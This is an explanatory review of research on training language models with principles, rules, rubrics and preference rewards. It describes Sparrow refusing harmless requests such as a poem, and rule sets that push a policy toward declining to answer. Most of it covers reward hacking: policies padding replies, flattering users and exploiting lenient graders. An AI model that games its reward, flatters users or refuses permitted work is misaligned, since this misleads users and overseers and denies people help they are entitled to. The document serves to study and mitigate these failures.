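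Kundu and colleagues tested whether one broad principle could replace a list of principles. They used Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic in which a grader reads a written principle and picks the better of two replies. The grader's choices train a reward model. Every label was therefore a comparison. The researchers varied how specific the principle was.

The specific version covered five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on a separate identity. It had four principles for each trait, and each comparison used one drawn at random. The general version used nine wordings of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity, such as asking which reply someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

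The researchers trained two general reward models. One used the same questions and replies as the specific version, so only the principles differed. The other used a different set of 97,706 prompts about a wider range of traits, so its results reflect changes in both the principles and the prompts.

The specific reward model did slightly better at detecting the traits, although the general ones nearly matched it on some. The general models did worst on insistence on a separate identity, where they preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the trait tests, the general principle appeared to work only at 175 billion parameters, the largest size tried.

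The results reversed on ordinary harmfulness. Kundu and colleagues tested the reward models on 500 pairs of replies where four crowdworkers had agreed which reply was less harmful. Both general models did better than the specific model, including the one trained on the same questions and replies as the specific model. The more general prompts improved the results further, and the model trained on them also beat the one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

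This is probably the best-controlled evidence on unlisted faults. On the same questions and replies, specific principles led to better detection of the faults they named, and the general principle led to better detection of faults that neither set named. But AI graders made all the training judgements, and people given the same principles might judge differently. The general principle was also not entirely general, because three of its nine wordings refer to the AI's own interests or desires, which gives the grader a strong hint about power-seeking and self-preservation.

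Kundu and colleagues then trained policies from the same starting model on the same prompts, a quarter of which were hostile. One policy's reward model combined the general principle with human helpfulness comparisons. Another policy's reward model combined principles about conventional harms with the same number of helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers found the first policy about as helpful as the second and nearly as harmless, although the first policy's reward model had not been trained on the hostile prompts.

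The policy trained on principles about conventional harms did not adequately learn to avoid the five traits, which its principles had not covered. The policy trained on the general principle did much better. However, its reward model had learned from thousands of prompts about those traits, so they were familiar to it even though the principle did not list them. The two reward models also learned from different replies, and the grader was told to reason differently for each, so the wording of the principles can't explain the whole result.

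A general principle also has drawbacks. Kundu and colleagues warn that it leaves the AI to decide what is good for humanity, and that its interpretation will depend on the culture and language of its training data. Caputo, discussing the same experiment, argues that making a principle more generally applicable may make it less transparent. This is a practical concern, because graders in later work disagreed about a principle on humanity's benefit in more than 85% of conversations.

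Mu and colleagues similarly objected that instructions like "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the grader wide discretion over what counts as harm, when a company may need a detailed policy on which requests to refuse and how. Kundu and colleagues also found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. A developer could use specific rules for known faults and a general principle as a check on everything else, much as Sparrow's list combined particular rules with a catch-all.

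### When following a rule makes the reply worse

In some transcripts, Sparrow applied its rules oddly. When a user asked what the lines on your palm mean, Sparrow took "your" to mean its own palm and replied that it didn't have a body. It also refused to write a rhyming poem about AI, saying that it wasn't human and had no opinions or feelings. Sparrow's rules forbid it to claim a body or feelings, but neither request required such a claim. The policy misapplied the rules, and a better-trained policy could have followed the same rules and fulfilled both requests.

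In another exchange, a rule came closer to producing a bad result. A user with a fever and a bad cough asked whether to go into the office. Sparrow said that it wasn't a doctor, but that going in sick was probably not good. Glaese and colleagues include this among their examples of avoiding harm. The useful part of the reply is arguably medical advice, and a stricter reading of the rule against giving such advice would have removed it.

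These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often rules backfire. Sparrow's training also combined rule judgements with overall preferences, so it is hard to tell which produced a particular reply. Figures on over-refusal don't measure how often rules backfire either, because a policy that over-refuses departs from the developer's rules, whereas the failures here come from following them.

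A developer could measure the problem by showing raters two replies, one that follows a rule and one that breaks it, and asking which is better. The raters would need to know the rule and its purpose. Many of Sparrow's preference raters didn't know the rules, so if they preferred a reply with medical advice, the rule against it may have been too strict, or they may have missed the risk it was meant to prevent. The developer would have to examine the cases where raters preferred the reply that broke the rule and decide which ones justify an exception.

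Some developers now ask the policy itself to recognise such cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, to make faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that faithfulness here means understanding what people want and value, and using judgement where that understanding is incomplete, rather than obeying them literally.

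OpenAI says its updated model guidelines are meant to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining under human oversight, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow them. The guidelines describe how models should act and provide no evidence that raters handle unforeseen cases better when they judge a reply as a whole.

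The change may also be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and still a set of rules of action. He also objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples teach a model little about difficult cases. A model can't learn what to do when a rule and common sense conflict from examples in which they agree.

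### Faults that no single reply contains

A rater who judges one reply at a time will miss some faults, whether they check the reply against a rule or judge it as a whole. Suppose many users ask a model to name a notable scientist. Charles Darwin and Marie Curie are both good answers. If the model almost never names a woman, its answers are biased as a group, but no individual answer breaks Sparrow's rule against stereotypes or gives a rater a reason to prefer a different one.

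The reward has the same blind spot. Suppose naming a man and naming a woman both earn the reward $r$, and the policy names a woman with probability $p$. Its average reward is

$$p\,r+(1-p)\,r=r,$$

whatever the value of $p$. The reward is the same for a policy that always names men as for one that names men and women equally often. If the more familiar name earns even slightly more, the policy can raise its average reward by giving that name every time, and only the penalty for moving away from the initial policy holds it back. This is true whether the reward comes from rules, overall preferences or both.

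Sparrow's bias score of 0.10 on the Winogender pronoun test means that about 55% of its answers reinforced a stereotype and 45% challenged one. Distinguishing that from an even split with reasonable confidence would take nearly 800 answers, so a rater who sees one conversation cannot detect the bias.

Training left a large bias in place on Winobias, another pronoun test. On its harder sentences, both the prompted Chinchilla model and the trained policy were about 36 percentage points more likely to be correct when the right answer fitted the stereotype. On BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, bias on ambiguous questions increased in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for physical appearance, disability and age.

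Glaese and colleagues compared the trained policy only with its starting point, so their experiment can't show whether the rule reward or the preference reward caused the increase. To find out, researchers would need to run the bias tests on policies trained with each reward alone. To train against the bias, a developer would need a reward that scores many replies together. Someone would also have to decide what share of the scientists should be women, which can't be determined from either kind of rater judgement used to train Sparrow.

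## What happens when a model is optimised hard against each signal

Testing a reward model on stored replies measures how often it judges those replies correctly. Training is a harder test because the policy keeps writing new replies, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more common even when their scores are wrong.

The standard training objective, which balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, has an exact solution:

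$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the initial policy's replies are all equally good, and the reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 of them correctly but overrates the other by 5 points. Overrated replies would make up 13% of the ideal policy's output with $\beta=1$ and 96% with $\beta=0.5$. A test on 200 random replies from the initial policy would probably include none of them.

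The formula is the same for rewards based on rules and rewards based on overall judgements, but the policy finds different mistakes to exploit.

### Length, flattery and confidence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models trained on comparisons. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human annotators, so they could check the gold score at any point in training. It rose, reached a peak and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence (the distance from the initial policy that the training penalty uses), the gain in gold score roughly follows

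$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. The best policy therefore lies at $1/e$, or about 37%, of the distance at which training has undone all its own gains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's choices as the gold standard.

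The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies length as the most common shortcut. Raters find complex answers hard to evaluate, reward models learn to associate length with quality, and policies then write longer replies that are no more accurate or helpful. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to replies that contained apologies.

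Training can turn raters' slight bias towards flattery into a strong tendency in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes replies that agree with a user's false belief more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for those replies than for corrections. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of only 0.2 points. If the initial policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, the ideal policy agrees 41% of the time at $\beta=0.2$ and 93% of the time at $\beta=0.05$.

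Hard optimisation can make agreement more common even when the reward model favours corrections on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing replies score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 3. Light training at $\beta=1$ makes agreement rarer, so a developer who tried only that would see the problem shrink. Harder training at $\beta=0.25$ makes agreement more common because the rare high scorers dominate. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps between agreement and correction were common and predicted which way the policy's behaviour moved.

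The clearest recent measurement of confident tone comes from an attempt to curb reply length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a reply, and ran each setting four times. The penalty shortened replies, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

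Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to correlations between features such as length and confidence. When a developer penalises one feature, the policy can still raise its score through another. Brevity may also do some harm by itself, since a short reply has less room to express doubt or show working. Training on the length penalty without the reward model would show how much harm comes from brevity alone.

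### Graders that give credit too easily

A policy trained on a rubric can exploit the grader by writing replies that get credit for criteria they don't meet. It can also exploit the rubric by writing replies that meet every criterion but are poor in ways the rubric doesn't mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of exploitation separately.

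Researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one copy learned from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models more capable than either grader (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same replies against the same rubrics, so any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's had to come from the graders.

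Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how often all three panel models rejected the training grader's newly awarded credits. With the weak grader, the share rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The results were similar when a different grader scored the medical policies on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept almost all of its gain.

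Some of the undeserved credits went to replies that met only half of a two-part criterion. In other cases, the grader inferred a claim that the reply never made, or accepted a mention of the general topic in place of the specific fact. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested for such errors by taking 1,000 replies and deleting the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

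The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. The panel models scored 79 to 81, the stronger training grader 80 and the weak one 75 to 76, so the stronger training grader matched the experts about as well as the panel did. The difference between the two training graders was modest on stored replies but became large once policies had trained against them.

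### Good scores on the rubric, worse answers

To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the stronger grader and had the panel compare it with the starting model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The panel also scored each quality from 1 to 7:

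| Quality, judged without the rubric | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Grading "without the rubric" still involved criteria. The instructions named the first five qualities and said that a long list with several errors, which is close to how the trained policy wrote, should score below a short, accurate reply. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so a longer reply could lose marks even if the same proportion of its claims were true. As replies satisfied more of the criteria that asked for content, the proportion of false claims hardly changed, but their number rose, which gave a patient more false claims to act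 on.

The rubrics favoured longer replies. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, replies grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the policy met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while the share it met of criteria about things to avoid fell slightly. Wu and colleagues' policy had padded its answers in much the same way when they removed the relevance reward.

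On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points and its replies grew less. Quality also fell less with a stronger grader. In medicine, GPT-5.4's scores for overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the stronger one, and in science they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so the link between the lopsided criteria and the worse answers is plausible but unproven.

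### Easy criteria and critical ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a different explanation, that the weighted sum lets a policy make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers had a grader score medical replies on two sets of criteria. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, the kind of score that training tries to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

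Before training, naming a relevant item in a reply, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy then trained on this reward answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers then changed the reward in various ways and retrained Qwen3-4B three times with each:

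| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be fully met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that cancel credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |
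| Weighted sum plus one criterion about appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups plus the same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shorter replies recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the grader to read the whole list and give an overall mark out of ten did as well as the rewritten groups, which suggests that much of the damage comes from scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores. In science, though, the single mark recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, against 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

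Every rubric-trained policy in the table still scored below the untrained model on appropriateness. These scores are imperfect, because the grader agreed with physicians slightly less often than physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced measure).

The effect of rubric training varied by field. On a smaller test that used the same four criteria in every field, training with the ordinary weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. When two graders compared replies without a rubric, both nearly always preferred the trained policy's replies on writing tasks. In science, however, among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 90.3% of the time. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but less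 focused, and the graders evidently differed on whether that made them better overall.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step. They scored all replies to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" then earns a reward only on steps that include that criterion.

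GPT-4o-mini graded the Qwen3 models during training, and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the results on prompts from other benchmarks. When the 8-billion-parameter medical policy was trained without dropout, its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. In science, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak.

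| 8-billion-parameter policy, steps 400–600 | No dropout | Half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: stronger grader's score | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine: criteria credited only by the training grader | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science: stronger grader's score | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science: criteria credited only by the training grader | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout therefore removed about a twelfth of the undeserved credit in medicine and a fifth in science. With dropout, the science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, about a quarter less than without it. The two-point gain in medicine is less certain. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but they trained a smaller medical policy twice with the same dropout rate and got average scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, which differ by more than two points.

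Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the shared requirement 50% of the time, and it raised the stronger grader's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated replies to the same prompt did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Dropout can't help with a fault that the rubric never mentions, because no subset of the criteria covers it.

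### Noticing and repairing the damage

When a grader gives credit too easily, a developer can have a stronger grader or a person check individual verdicts, and the disagreements show which criteria the policy is exploiting. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a second grader. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how probable those replies were under the same policy without the rubric. This probability stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak grader's score kept rising.

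Checking verdicts against the rubric won't reveal faults the rubric leaves out. The researchers found those faults by asking for judgements made without the rubric, so a developer who trains on rules still needs some overall judgements to find what the rules miss.

When a reward model is trained on overall judgements, new comparisons can show that raters no longer like the policy's replies as much as the score predicts, but they can't show why. The developer has to guess at features such as length or flattery and measure each one. If the raters like being agreed with, the comparisons may not even show that there is a problem.

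The repairs differ in how much work they take. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one sentence to every rubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, and regrouping the existing criteria raised it to 34.9. Both changes required retraining the policy but no new human labels. Fan and Yoon changed the grading itself, so that the score for a criterion can't exceed the lowest of three scores, which rate whether the reply satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports it. Together with continual revision of the criteria and other changes, this raised accuracy on a medical question set by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training.

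New comparisons help most when the reward model errs because it has seen too few replies like the policy's current ones. Meta collected new comparisons before each round of Llama 2 training for this reason. The size of the benefit is hard to predict because Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes. More comparisons also can't remove a bias that the raters share. If raters choose the flattering reply 55% of the time, a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of that preference.

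Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, which they calculate to be just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To apply it, a developer needs to detect when a reply endorses a user's false belief, which amounts to a rule judgement. As with the length penalty, training might then increase some other feature that raters like.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of replies can show whether such a repair succeeded, moved the problem elsewhere or overcorrected, even if the true quality of every reply is known. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend testing replies from policies optimised against the repaired reward, and tracking several features at once. The proof covers any numerical reward, so a developer who adds a criterion to a rubric should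 test the change in the same way.

### What human rule judgements might change

All four rubric studies used graders both to supply the training reward and to judge the finished policies. Three of them took most of their training rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated criteria. Fan and Yoon saw a similar split between the training grader's score and stronger graders' scores when they trained on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians.

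A human rater checking whether a reply asks where the patient lives would probably notice if that question had been deleted, so the high rate of undeserved credit may not apply to human raters. But training would still need a reward model to predict their judgements, as Sparrow's did, and the policy can exploit that model's mistakes even if the human labels are perfect.

Faults missing from the list should matter whoever does the judging. Even if people accurately applied rubrics that mostly reward added content, the policy would still gain by padding its replies. Most of Sparrow's rules forbid something, so they would instead encourage the policy to decline to answer, which Glaese and colleagues noted is the easiest way to avoid breaking them. To see how far either tendency goes with human rule judgements, researchers would have to keep training a policy well after its replies stop improving,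 and have new raters judge those replies at intervals, both rule by rule and as a whole.
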